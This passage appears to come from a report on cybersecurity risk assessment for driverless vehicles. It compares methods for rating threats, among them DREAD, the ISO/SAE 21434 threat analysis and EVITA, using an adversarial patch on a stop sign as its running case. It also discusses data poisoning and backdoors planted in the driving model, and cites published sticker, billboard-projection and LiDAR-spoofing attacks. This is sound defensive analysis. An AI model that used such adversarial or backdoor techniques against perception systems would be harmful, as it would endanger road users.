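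The scenarios vary widely. In one, an attacker makes a car's battery overheat and burn. In others, an attacker slips a backdoor into a widely used open-source library, or a hostile country forces a manufacturer to manipulate its fleet. No test could have put these on one scale, but the ratings were enough to reduce 107 candidates to a list that officials could discuss in detail.

The scale is coarse, though. The Group calls sabotage through a coerced supplier a "black swan" event, which usually means something very rare, yet it has the same "medium" likelihood as an attack someone might attempt with a sticker. The document describing the method is internal, so outsiders cannot check what range "medium" covers.

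One of the published reasons is also questionable. The experts gave lower impact scores to scenarios in which suppliers pass vehicle data to foreign authorities, because such data collection is already happening. That doesn't make the harm smaller; if anything, it is a reason to raise the likelihood. The Group adds that the point does not diminish the real risks to EU security. Because it published the reason, a reader who disagrees can correct the rating.

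### Adversarial techniques and tampering during training

Two of the fourteen top risks concern direct manipulation of the vehicle's AI. In RS_50, an attacker uses "adversarial techniques" to change how the automated driving system functions. In RS_51, a hostile country interferes with the system during training, so that it behaves unexpectedly in certain situations abroad. The vehicle might dangerously misread the road, or become a weapon at a set moment or on a particular command. RS_50 includes evasion attacks such as the patch. RS_51 is a form of poisoning, and the version triggered by a command is a backdoor.

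The case for RS_50 rests mainly on experiments. The Group cites 2018 work in which Eykholt and colleagues misled sign classifiers with patterned black-and-white stickers under varying physical conditions. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard for a split second, and a car's autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. In 2025, Sato and colleagues showed that false LiDAR signals could work from 110 metres away against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. The experts considered such attacks plausible and thought a successful one could easily kill people, especially if it was carried out on a large scale.

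The Group classifies attacks of this kind under processing and decision-making systems. Risks to sensors generally scored lower, because the harm in many of the demonstrated attacks comes from how the vehicle interprets the data. At the junction, for example, the taxi's camera captures the patched sign correctly, but the recogniser misidentifies it. An assessor who classified the patch under "camera" and copied the typical sensor rating would underrate the risk.

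RS_51 depends much more on an argument about motives. Manufacturers normally want their systems to work, because failures lead to lawsuits and damage their reputation. A government can override those incentives by coercing a supplier within its jurisdiction. The supplier already has legitimate access to the vehicle and can deliver changes through ordinary over-the-air updates, where they may go unnoticed at first. The Group also expects this kind of interference to be very hard to assess.

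So RS_50 and RS_51 have the same rating but need different responses. The Group concludes that current type-approval rules address RS_50 if manufacturers implement them adequately, while the rules do too little about high-risk suppliers. It recommends that the Commission and member states find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on them. Without the reasons, the two identical ratings would not have supported that distinction. (One passage in the Group's conclusions gives the number RS_50 to interference by suppliers; the description matches RS_51.)

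### Scores without reasons

DREAD, a scoring scheme that some assessors use after STRIDE, shows what can go wrong when experts leave out their reasons. The name stands for damage potential, reproducibility (how reliably an attack works again), exploitability, affected users and discoverability (how easily somebody can find the weakness). *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scored 42 threats to autonomous vehicles on all five and averaged the scores for each threat.

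| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing the driving computer's identity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Stealing sensor information | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Tampering with the environment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Poisoning the decision model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

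The first five threats on their list, including the top two rows here, have identical scores in every category. Spoofing the driving computer and stealing sensor information both score 4 for damage, although the first lets an attacker send commands to the vehicle's actuators and the second lets an attacker look at its camera images. It is hard to see why both deserve a 4, and harder to see why adversarial visual input, for which the example is a stop sign read as a speed sign, deserves only a 3.

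The running case fits two of the entries. "Tampering with the environment" includes attacks with printed images and averages 2.8, one of the twelve lowest scores. "Adversarial visual input" covers special patterns that confuse an object detector and averages 3.8, the highest score on the list. The entries differ by three points on both exploitability and affected users. Wong Paz and colleagues describe both attacks and suggest defences but don't explain the scores, so a manufacturer cannot tell which score to trust.

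The meaning of "affected users" also seems to change partway through the list. The first eighteen threats all score 3 or lower, and the rest score 3 or higher. Perhaps the earlier scores count only the people inside one car and the later ones count everyone who owns a similar vehicle, but without a written definition readers have to guess.

Three of the averages are wrong. The largest error is for an attack on the vehicle's modem, which scored 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. These scores average 3.2, but Wong Paz and colleagues give 2.6, which moves the attack from above the five tied threats to below them.

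DREAD also has no category for how likely anyone is to try an attack. Wong Paz and colleagues note that their score for the physical destruction of sensors is relatively high because the attack is easy, although they expect it to be rare.

The scores are judgements, even though they look more exact than "high" or "medium". A manufacturer learns less from an average of 3.8 for model poisoning than from one sentence on who could alter the training data and how anyone would notice.

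### The patch, rated in words

The running case can now get its first rating, on a three-level scale. The risk follows the pattern in the ratings by Pavlitska and colleagues, where high impact with medium feasibility gives a high risk. Here, high impact with low feasibility gives a medium risk.

The impact rating is high because, with no driver to brake, a missed sign could lead to a fatal collision. Often there will be no crossing vehicle, or the taxi will detect one and stop, so the rating describes a credible bad outcome rather than the usual one.

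The attack's feasibility is **medium**. Placing the patch takes little money and no access to the taxi. Designing it is harder, because the attacker has only a substitute model and the pattern must work in real road conditions. Altered traffic signs have reached level III on the concreteness scale, which supports a rating of "medium" better than "low".

The risk is **high**. Pavlitska and colleagues gave the same rating to a sticker on a vehicle, a similar attack that also requires the attacker to get close.

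The rating depends on the missing information about the map. If an up-to-date map lists the sign, and the planner follows the map when the camera disagrees, the attacker has to defeat both. Feasibility then falls to low and the risk to medium. If the planner uses the camera's reading instead, the map doesn't lower the risk. Until the company knows which design it has, the assessor should keep the rating at high and record the condition that would change it.

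An assessor could rate other threats from the list in the same way.

| Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, with no second source for the sign | High: collision at the junction | Medium: easy to place, difficult to design | High |
| Patch, with a map that the planner obeys | High: same collision | Low: attacker must defeat the map too | Medium |
| Backdoor in the sign data | High: any taxi may miss a sign with the trigger | Medium: needs access to the data or labels | High |
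| Copied model | Medium: lost trade secret, easier patch design | Medium: needs a taxi's computer and many queries | Medium |

The ratings already help the company set priorities. It should deal with the patch and the backdoor before the copied model. Its cheapest next step is to find out what the planner does when the map and the camera disagree.

### What the manufacturer still cannot decide

The manufacturer will next want to know how much a defence reduces the risk. Suppose retraining the recogniser on altered signs halves the share of approaches on which the patch works. The attacker still needs the same materials, skill and access, so an expert would probably leave the feasibility at medium and the risk at high, even though the defence may have prevented half of the missed signs.

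Suppose that a second defence costs ten times as much and makes the patch work on only one approach in a hundred. The expert might lower the feasibility rating to low, but that change would not show whether the improvement was worth the money. The map changed the rating because it added an obstacle that the attacker must overcome. Verbal ratings reflect that kind of change fairly well, but they are poor at expressing how often an attack still succeeds.

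Pavlitska and colleagues recommend better physical robustness and adversarial training against the sticker, but they do not rate the threat again with those defences in place. A second rating would be good practice, although with only three categories, many useful improvements would not change the rating.

Verbal ratings also don't rank threats within a category. The patch and the backdoor are both rated high, although the patch affects a single junction and the backdoor could affect every taxi that runs the model. An assessor can split "high" into two or three levels to separate some threats, but those that share a level remain unranked.

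Assessors also cannot add the ratings together. A company with a medium risk at each of forty junctions cannot tell from the assessment whether the total exceeds one high risk elsewhere. The assessment gives no expected number of collisions per year, which an insurer would want in order to set a premium and a company would need to compare the cost of daily sign inspections with the harm they prevent.

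Consulting more experts would not fill most of these gaps. To find out what retraining achieves, for example, the manufacturer has to test the recogniser on patched signs before and after, and count how often it misses them.

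## The case for the automotive cybersecurity standard

ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, gives companies a common way to reach and record risk ratings. Without one, two companies that rate the same attack "medium" may mean different things. The standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) still depends on judgement, but the assessor makes one small judgement at a time and records each result. Anyone who disagrees with the final risk value can look for the step that caused the disagreement.

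### What companies gain from a shared procedure

A driverless taxi contains parts from many companies. The camera, sign recogniser and planner may each come from a different one. The taxi company has to combine their risk assessments, which is difficult if each firm used its own scale. Even a shared scoring scheme may not help. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* uses DREAD and gives an attack on a vehicle's camera an average of 4.8, from scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 5. Wong Paz and colleagues also use DREAD and give adversarial visual input 3.8. A reader can't tell whether the two papers disagree about the attack or only about what the scores mean.

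ISO/SAE 21434 defines terms such as asset, attack path and damage scenario for everyone in the supply chain. It also provides for a cybersecurity interface agreement, in which a customer and a supplier agree how to divide the work. For example, the firm that trains the recogniser could list the threats to the training data, and the taxi company could rate the harm at each junction because it knows where its taxis drive.

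Assessors also produce records that others can trace. Each requirement has an identifier, such as RQ-05-14 for the fourteenth provision in Clause 5, and so does each "work product", the result of an activity that fulfils a requirement. Many activities start from the work products of earlier ones. If a new engineer asks why the planner must obey the map when the camera reports no stop sign, they can follow the records from that rule back to a cybersecurity goal, a risk value, a threat scenario and finally an asset.

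Auditors can use the same records. A manufacturer collects them in a cybersecurity case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard guides audits of a company's organisation and that a TARA supplies evidence for vehicle type approval under UN Regulation 155. The standard is voluntary, although ISO/SAE describe it as increasingly "a de facto requirement". The British Standards Institution lists ISO/SAE 21434 as current but under review.

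An auditor can check from the paperwork that every step was done and that the points add up, but not that an attacker really needs only a week. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard covers what an assessor has to do but not how, and that it does not fix exactly what the rating levels mean. Two companies can therefore both follow it and still reach different risk values for the same patch. But they can compare their records line by line, which they couldn't do if one had recorded only "high" and the other only "medium".

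### EVITA and HEAVENS

Much of the method is older than the standard. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) traces it back to EVITA, a 2009 project to protect the electronics inside vehicles. EVITA assessors draw an attack tree, add up points for the attacker's effort, and rate safety, financial, operational and privacy harm each from 0 to 4. EVITA influenced a second method, HEAVENS, and the guideline SAE J3061, which both followed in 2016. ISO/SAE 21434 then replaced J3061. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), HEAVENS 2.0 added damage scenarios and attack paths to match the new standard.

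EVITA has two features useful for self-driving vehicles. Its top safety level covers life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles, so it can distinguish a backdoor that affects a whole fleet from an adversarial patch that endangers one taxi at a time. It also rates controllability, from C1, where an average human response could avoid the accident, to C4, where nobody could avoid it. For a driverless taxi, an assessor would probably choose C4 unless the automated system could prevent the collision itself.

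EVITA's result is harder to use because it gives a separate risk level for each category and has no formula for combining them. In one of Abouelnaga and Jakobs's examples, an attacker fakes traffic conditions so that roadside equipment announces false speed limits. On a scale from R0 to R7+, the risk is R5 for safety, R4 for financial harm and R6 for operational harm. Benyahya and colleagues consider EVITA and HEAVENS well suited to traditional in-vehicle systems but say the two methods don't deal well with the threats that come with high automation.

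### From assets to impact

Before starting a TARA, the assessor defines the item by recording its boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and any security assumptions. For the driverless taxi, the assessor would record here whether the planner has a map that lists the stop sign. The TARA itself has seven activities.

| Activity | What the assessor records | Entry for the patch |
|---|---|---|
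| Asset identification | Assets, the properties they need, and the damage scenarios that follow if they lose them | Integrity of the camera input; the taxi fails to stop and hits a crossing vehicle |
| Threat scenario identification | What could compromise the asset | A printed patch keeps the recogniser from reporting the sign |
| Impact rating | The harm to road users in four categories | Severe for safety |
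| Attack path analysis | The attacker's steps | Train a substitute model, design a patch, fix it to the sign |
| Attack feasibility rating | How easily an attacker can complete the path | Depends on what the attacker needs |
| Risk value determination | A number from 1 to 5 for impact and feasibility together | Depends on the feasibility rating |
| Risk treatment decision | Whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Reduce, if the value is high |

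The four impact categories are the same as in EVITA, but the levels are negligible, moderate, major and severe. Assessors take the safety levels from ISO 26262, the standard for harm from malfunctions. Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, lists example criteria from the standard, which give these ratings for the patch:

| Category | Impact | Reason |
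|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | The collision could kill someone |
| Financial | Major | The other driver suffers a substantial loss but can overcome it |
| Operational | Severe | The taxi loses a core function, recognising a stop sign |
| Privacy | Negligible | The patch reveals no personal data |

A damage scenario has to affect a road user, which includes passengers, pedestrians and vehicle owners. If someone copies the sign recogniser, the manufacturer loses a trade secret, but no road user has been harmed yet. Under the four standard categories, copying the model would matter only as a step towards another attack, such as one using a better adversarial patch. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that a company may add categories if it justifies them, so the manufacturer could add one for its own commercial losses.

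Benyahya and colleagues describe a way to combine the four ratings into one. Negligible, moderate, major and severe count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, and the overall impact is

I = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy.

Some of the trade-offs in this formula are questionable. A severe financial loss adds 1,000 points, the same as a fatal injury, and a severe privacy breach adds 100, the same as a major safety impact. If the assessor keeps the categories separate, as Ghosh does, each gets its own risk value and there is no need to weigh money against deaths.

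### Three ways to rate feasibility

Assessors rate each attack path as high, medium, low or very low. Companies can choose among three example rating methods in an annex to the standard.

The **attack-potential method** measures how much effort an attacker needs. Its authors adapted it from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The assessor picks one level for each of five factors and adds up the points. Breier and Hou list these example values:

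| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; one month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

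| Total points | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity reflects the type and duration of access the attacker needs. "Knowledge of the item" means information about the design, so a highly skilled engineer who has read only published papers scores high on expertise but zero on knowledge.

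The second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The assessor calculates an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the attack vector, the route the attacker uses. C is the complexity of the attack, P is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U is whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Each possible answer has a fixed weight, with higher weights for conditions that make the attack easier. C ranges from 0.44 to 0.77, P from 0.27 to 0.85, and U from 0.62 to 0.85. V is 0.20 for a physical attack and 0.85 for one over a network. (Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the top value for V, but only 0.85 produces the maximum score of 3.89 that Breier and Hou report for a network attack.) A score of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility.

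The **attack-vector method** uses only the route:

| Attack vector | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Network, for example over the internet | High |
| Adjacent, for example over a nearby wireless connection | Medium |
| Local | Low |
| Physical | Very low |

The attack-vector method is the quickest, and it makes sense for attacks on a vehicle's computers, since an attacker on the internet can reach many more cars than one who has to open each bonnet. But it ignores every other factor, so a network attack that takes five experts a year gets the same rating as one that a novice can download.

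### The patch in points

The attack-potential method gives very different ratings for the patch depending on what the attacker needs. If published methods and ordinary equipment are enough, a proficient attacker can design a working patch within a week. If the attacker needs the confidential production model, an expert takes up to six months and uses specialised equipment to obtain it and design the patch.

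| Factor | Public methods are enough | Attacker needs the production model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One week: 1 | Six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 38 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low |
| Risk value for severe impact | 5 | 2 |

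The risk values come from the standard's example matrix, which combines the four impact levels with the four feasibility levels. Because the impact is severe, even very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2, compared with 1 if the impact were major.

The taxi company therefore has to find out which column describes the real attack. That depends mainly on whether patches designed on a substitute model also fool the company's recogniser. If they often do, the attacker doesn't need the production model and the first column applies. The company can test this by training a few substitute models, designing patches on them and showing the patches to its recogniser.

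When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, an example in the standard uses the highest feasibility rating among them, so the patch made with public methods would make the rating high. Breier and Hou reach the same result without using the points. They say one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. The patch needs less of all five and leads to the same collision, so the harder path cannot raise the risk while the easier one remains open.

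Choosing the second column would be unwise until the company has tested whether patches transfer. Breier and Hou, who write about hardware attacks, argue that a rating of "very low" is a claim of strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked it. Under their rules, the assessor gives no credit for resistance without evidence, and treats knowledge as public unless the attacker needs controlled information that a spare unit would not reveal. The same rules make sense for a secret model. They also limit how much an assessor's assumptions can change a rating, a problem Breier and Hou found serious.

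A spare unit would help this attacker. The recogniser was confidential, but the company had put a copy in every taxi. Suppose an expert buys the computer from a scrapped taxi and extracts the recogniser within a month. The attack scores 4 points for the month it takes, 6 for the expertise, 0 for public knowledge, 1 for easy access to the sign and 4 for specialised equipment. The total of 15 means medium feasibility, which combined with severe impact gives a risk value of 4.

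The map could reduce the risk much more. Suppose the planner obeys a map that lists the sign, so the attacker must also remove the sign from the map data. If this takes an expert six months and requires confidential knowledge, difficult access and specialised equipment, the map attack alone scores 17 + 6 + 7 + 10 + 4 = 44. When an attacker must complete several steps, EVITA gives the combination the lowest feasibility rating of any step. Feasibility therefore falls to very low and the risk value to 2, even if the patch is easy to make.

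The earlier verbal rating for the attack without the map was medium feasibility, one level below the "high" in the first column, because the patch is hard to design. The points reflect that difficulty only through the time and skill the attacker needs, and a week of proficient work adds just 4 points. Neither the points nor the verbal ratings measure how often the finished patch works.

### Does a sticker on a sign count as physical access?

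The other two methods depend on how the assessor classifies the attack vector. If the patch counts as a physical attack, the vector method rates it very low straight away. The CVSS method gives the same result. With the most favourable values for the attacker, the score is

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91,

which is still below the cut-off of 1.05. With high complexity, which fits the work of designing a patch, it is 0.52. No physical attack can get any rating other than very low under either method, as Breier and Hou point out. The risk value for the patch would then be 2 even if anyone could print one at home in an afternoon.

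There is some reason to call the attack physical, because the attacker has to go to the junction and attach an object to the sign. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise gave "physical access" as their reason for rating a crafted object placed in the scene as medium feasibility.

An attacker who puts a patch on a sign needs access to the sign, not to the taxi. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the attack vector as the logical and physical distance between the attacker and the item or component, which here is the recogniser inside the taxi. The attacker never touches the recogniser and may be elsewhere when the taxi arrives. Physical access normally limits an attacker to one vehicle at a time, which helps to justify a low rating, but a patch on a sign affects every taxi that drives past.

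None of the other vectors fits well either. "Network", "adjacent" and "local" describe ways to reach a computer, and a camera's view of a street sign is not much like any of them. If the assessor chooses "adjacent" because the taxi has to come close to the patch, the vector method gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4, twice the value for a physical attack with the same patch. The CVSS rating would also rise above very low, because an adjacent attack that needs no privileges or user interaction scores about 1.6 even with high complexity.

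An assessor should therefore rate the patch by attack potential and state that the window of opportunity refers to the sign. Breier and Hou likewise recommend the attack-potential method for serious attacks through a vehicle's hardware. A company that uses only the vector or CVSS method will probably underrate every attack that changes what the vehicle sees.

### A TARA of camera perception

Ghosh applied the standard's procedure to a learned classifier, much like the taxi's recogniser, that identifies objects in images from a self-driving vehicle's cameras. The dissertation names seven assets, from "camera vision" to the classifier's code, along with six damage scenarios and 23 threat scenarios. Ghosh used STRIDE to find the threats but left out repudiation and elevation of privilege because they did not apply to these assets. The ratings are examples for comparing methods, not measurements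 from a particular vehicle.

The risk value depends heavily on how the damage scenario is worded. Physical injury to occupants or other road users is a severe safety impact, but Ghosh lists misclassifying an object at a four-way stop under traffic violations and rates these as a moderate financial impact. When feasibility is high, the injury scenario has a risk value of 5 and the traffic violation a value of 3. An assessor who described the patch only as "taxi breaks a traffic rule" could therefore miss the possibility of a fatal collision, even if the rest of the assessment was correct.

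Ghosh assesses feasibility with the attack-potential method and gives tape on a traffic sign as an example of an easy attack. A layman can apply the tape within a day, with public knowledge, unlimited opportunity and no special equipment. Every factor scores 0, so the attack is highly feasible. This assumes that ordinary tape is enough. A patch designed against a model takes more work and scores 5 points, but it still rates as highly feasible.

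Ghosh also publishes the points for five attack paths:

| Threat | Attack path | Points | Rating in the dissertation | Rating by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with camera vision | Sticker on the lens | 4 | High | High |
| Tampering with camera vision | Remote attack on the camera's automatic controls | 15 | High | Medium |
| Spoofing camera vision | Lens flare or ghost image from a distance | 34 | Medium | Very low |
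| Tampering with the classifier's code | Physical access to the vehicle's network or control unit | 27 | Very low | Very low |
| Tampering with the classifier's code | Malware | 18 | Medium | Medium |

Two of the five ratings contradict the cut-offs. The first error doesn't change the overall result, because the sticker on the lens already makes tampering highly feasible. The second affects which threats are selected for treatment. Ghosh gives the lens-flare threat a risk value of 4 for physical injury, but the standard's matrix gives 2 when feasibility is very low. Ghosh selects this threat and two others because most of their risk values are between 3 and 5, and with the corrected rating it would no longer qualify. This is a good argument for the standard's record-keeping, because a reader can find the mistake by adding up the points that Ghosh published.

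Ghosh calculates the risk value with a formula instead of the example matrix:

R = 1 + I × F

The formula assigns values of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 to negligible, moderate, major and severe impact, and the same values to the four feasibility levels from very low to high. For severe impact, it gives a risk value of 5 when feasibility is high and 1 when feasibility is very low. The matrix gives 2 in the very low feasibility case. The difference is small, but under the formula a potentially fatal attack can get the same risk value as a harmless one, so the matrix seems better for a taxi that carries passengers.

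The dissertation also compares TARA with STPA-Sec, a method that starts from unacceptable losses and looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system and its surroundings. STPA-Sec led Ghosh directly to the possibility of someone changing an object's appearance with tape, paint or a mask. All seven assets in the TARA are inside the vehicle, so road signs are not among them. However, STPA-Sec has no built-in way to rate risk.

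Ghosh concludes that ISO/SAE 21434 covers electrical and electronic assets in a vehicle, not objects around it. That is correct about the assets, but the standard can still cover the patch because an attack path can start outside the vehicle. The assessor lists the recogniser as the asset and the sign as part of the attack path.

Ghosh then proposes a combined method with a sixth feasibility factor for the robustness of the AI model. An attack on a more robust model scores more points. This fills a gap, since the five original factors, like the verbal ratings, may not change when the company retrains its recogniser. The examples need more work, however. Ghosh gives an attack with a patch on the back of a truck 9 points when the model has a weak defence, and rates its feasibility as moderate. Another attack, on a model with no defence, scores 8 and is rated "high", even though both totals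 fall into the same published band of 7 to 12.

The bigger problem with the new impact formula is that its results don't fit the impact scale, which only goes up to 3. The formula multiplies the severity of crashes by how often they occur, then adds recovery time in months and financial loss in millions of dollars. Ghosh uses Michigan crash data from December 2022, which give pedestrians a severity of 1.298, an occurrence of 0.0253, a recovery time of 4.65 and a loss of 259.9. The total is about 265, nearly all of it from financial loss, while severity times occurrence contributes only about 0.03. An assessor would have to rescale the terms before using them. Benyahya and colleagues acknowledge that the combined method addresses threats specific to perception but say it complicates the risk calculation. For the taxi, the original TARA with the sign written into the attack path is easier to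 check.

### From a risk value to a decision

Once it has the risk value, the taxi company still has to choose a treatment. The patch has a value of 5, so the company would probably reduce the risk. It could set a cybersecurity goal that a taxi must still stop if someone alters a single sign, and meet the goal by making the planner follow the map. If the company instead shares the risk, or retains it based on assumptions, it records its reasons as a cybersecurity claim. For example, it could claim that patches designed on other models do not work on its recogniser. It then has to watch for evidence against the claim, such as a new paper on patches that transfer well between models.

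*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) explains that under the standard, a TARA leads to goals, but companies do not have to trace each goal to a rule on a particular device. Starting from 37 threats and 24 goals for a carmaker's factory network, Medam and Quinelato derived 23 access rules, which covered 11 of the 13 goals in scope. The other two goals were recorded but had no rule to enforce them. A taxi company could have the same problem if its records included the goal of stopping despite an altered sign but nobody had changed the planner.

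A full TARA is also slow. Medam and Quinelato cite interviews with 15 practitioners who found it labour-intensive because they lacked automated tools, and who were dissatisfied with the available threat catalogues. Slowness is a problem for learned components because the taxis may have a different recogniser by the time a months-long assessment is finished.

Language models can do some of the work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that generates attack trees and risk evaluations from a description of a vehicle's components. Its attack trees were better than those of human experts in all six test scenarios. A company could use such a tool to repeat the TARA after every model update, but it would still have to test each new recogniser on patched signs to check whether "one week" and "public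 knowledge" were the right entries.

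## The case for scoring and measuring attacks

A taxi company can measure how often an attack works by testing its recogniser on patched signs. Neither a verbal rating nor the standard's points include that rate. For example, the recogniser in a test taxi might miss a patched stop sign on 60 of 100 approaches, then on 30 of 100 after retraining on altered signs.

With figures like these, the company can compare two defences and rank attacks that are all rated "high". Another team can repeat the test to see whether the result holds. But the test has to be large enough. A drop from 60 to 30 in 100 approaches is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop from 6 to 3 in 10 easily could be.

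Some numerical methods, like DREAD, use judgements instead of measurements. Their scores make threats easy to sort, but they are only as good as those judgements and the formula that combines them.

### Eight types of attack, three scored metrics

An attack that works well in a laboratory may be too impractical for anyone to bother using. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a laser attack that has a high success rate but requires equipment that costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. The paper therefore defines "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that somebody will use a given type of attack in real life.

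They surveyed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and found eight types. They also chose seven metrics that could affect whether an attacker adopts one:

- how much the attacker must know about the system
- how often the attack succeeds
- how well it copes with different weather and light
- how easily someone can deploy it
- how stealthy it is
- what it costs
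- whether researchers tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle

As a first trial, they scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost, the criteria they consider most direct. For deployability and stealthiness, a high rating counts as 1, medium as 2/3 and low as 1/3. Cost is scored in reverse, so a low-cost attack gets 1. The risk score is the product of the three values. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.3.

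| Attack type | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Published score | With 1, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | High | High | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Camouflage sticker | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Light projection, laser or infrared light, acoustic signal (each) | Low | Low | High | 0.04 | 0.03 |

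A printed image, such as a poster of a pedestrian, ranks first because anyone can put one up and it can pass for a roadside advertisement. A patch is slightly less stealthy because its pattern looks like noise. Camouflage also looks like noise, and it takes more work because it must cover the whole object.

### Changing the level values

Chakraborty and Chen call their level values subjective and say that finding the actual ones would take a user study. They say the values are still right in that a higher value means attackers are more likely to use the attack. That supports the order of the levels but not the equal steps between them. An assessor who chose 1, 0.5 and 0.3 would keep the same order of levels, but 3D objects would score 0.30 and camouflage 0.25, which would reverse their ranking.

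Among the top four attack types, only the order of third and fourth depends on the values chosen for high, medium and low. If high is 1, medium is M and low is L, the printed image always scores 1 and the patch M, so they stay first and second. Camouflage scores M² and a 3D object scores L, so camouflage ranks higher only if M² is greater than L. The other four types come last whatever the values.

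Only third place is in doubt, but this matters because Chakraborty and Chen recommend that policymakers and developers concentrate on the top three types of attack. Their policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), repeats this advice. It says there are eight types of attack, but its table lists only seven and leaves out 3D objects.

### Does independence justify multiplying?

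Chakraborty and Chen present the score as a probability. If A means that an attacker uses the attack, and R₁ to Rₙ are its ratings on the metrics, their rule is

P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A | R₁) × … × P(A | Rₙ).

They justify the multiplication by saying that the metrics affect the attacker's choice independently, but independence isn't enough to justify it. Suppose that attackers use one in ten of all possible attacks, and that three metrics are unrelated to which ones they use. Each probability on the right-hand side is then 0.1. The correct answer is also 0.1, since the metrics add no information, but multiplying gives 0.001.

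If the metrics are independent both among all attacks and among the attacks that people use, the correct formula is

P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A | R₁) × … × P(A | Rₙ) / P(A)ⁿ⁻¹.

P(A) is the base rate, the chance that an attack is used, ignoring its metrics. If it is the same for every type of attack, dividing by it changes all the scores by the same factor without changing their order, so the published scores can still serve as a ranking index. But they are not probabilities. A patch attack's score of 0.67 does not mean it has a two-thirds chance of happening, and the printed image's score of 1 does not mean it is certain to happen.

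The metrics probably aren't independent either. The policy brief defines deployability by the time, effort and resources an attack takes, and cost by the expense of tools, resources and personnel. Both definitions include resources, so an attack that needs a van full of equipment loses points on both metrics.

### What the score leaves out

None of the three metrics measures harm. A poster of a pedestrian might make a taxi brake suddenly, while a patch on a stop sign might send it into crossing traffic. The poster scores higher because it is stealthier, but the patch could easily be more dangerous. "Daily-life risk" is therefore closer to what the risk standards call likelihood than to what they call risk.

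Ratings that include harm can be very different. *SoK* gives the highest risk rating, 5 out of 5, to the projected images that Nassi and colleagues used to deceive driver-assistance systems. Chakraborty and Chen cite the same experiment as an example of light projection, which scores 0.04. *SoK* gives the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues only 2 out of 5, whereas patches score 0.67 here.

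Harm is only part of the reason. *SoK* also counts the knowledge an attacker needs, and it treats the stickers as requiring full knowledge of the model, while the projection needs none. Chakraborty and Chen instead count stealthiness, and a projector on the pavement is easy to spot. Both choices are defensible, but a company that used only one of these rankings could spend its money defending against the wrong attack.

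The patch at the junction scores 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. If the attacker made the pattern look like ordinary graffiti, an assessor might raise stealthiness to high and the score to 1. The company's own defences don't affect the score. A map that lists the stop sign lowered both earlier ratings, but neither the map nor retraining the recogniser changes the 0.67, because the patch is still just as cheap, stealthy and easy to put up.

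Chakraborty and Chen plan to add the four missing metrics, use a more standardised and data-driven approach with a user study, and cover more AI components and cyberattacks. Adding the attack success rate alone would help. With the figures from the test taxi, the patch would score 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 before retraining and 0.20 afterwards.

The metric for how researchers tested the attack is poorly suited to the formula because, like the concreteness levels, it measures the evidence for an attack rather than how dangerous the attack is.

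### Measuring a poisoned recogniser

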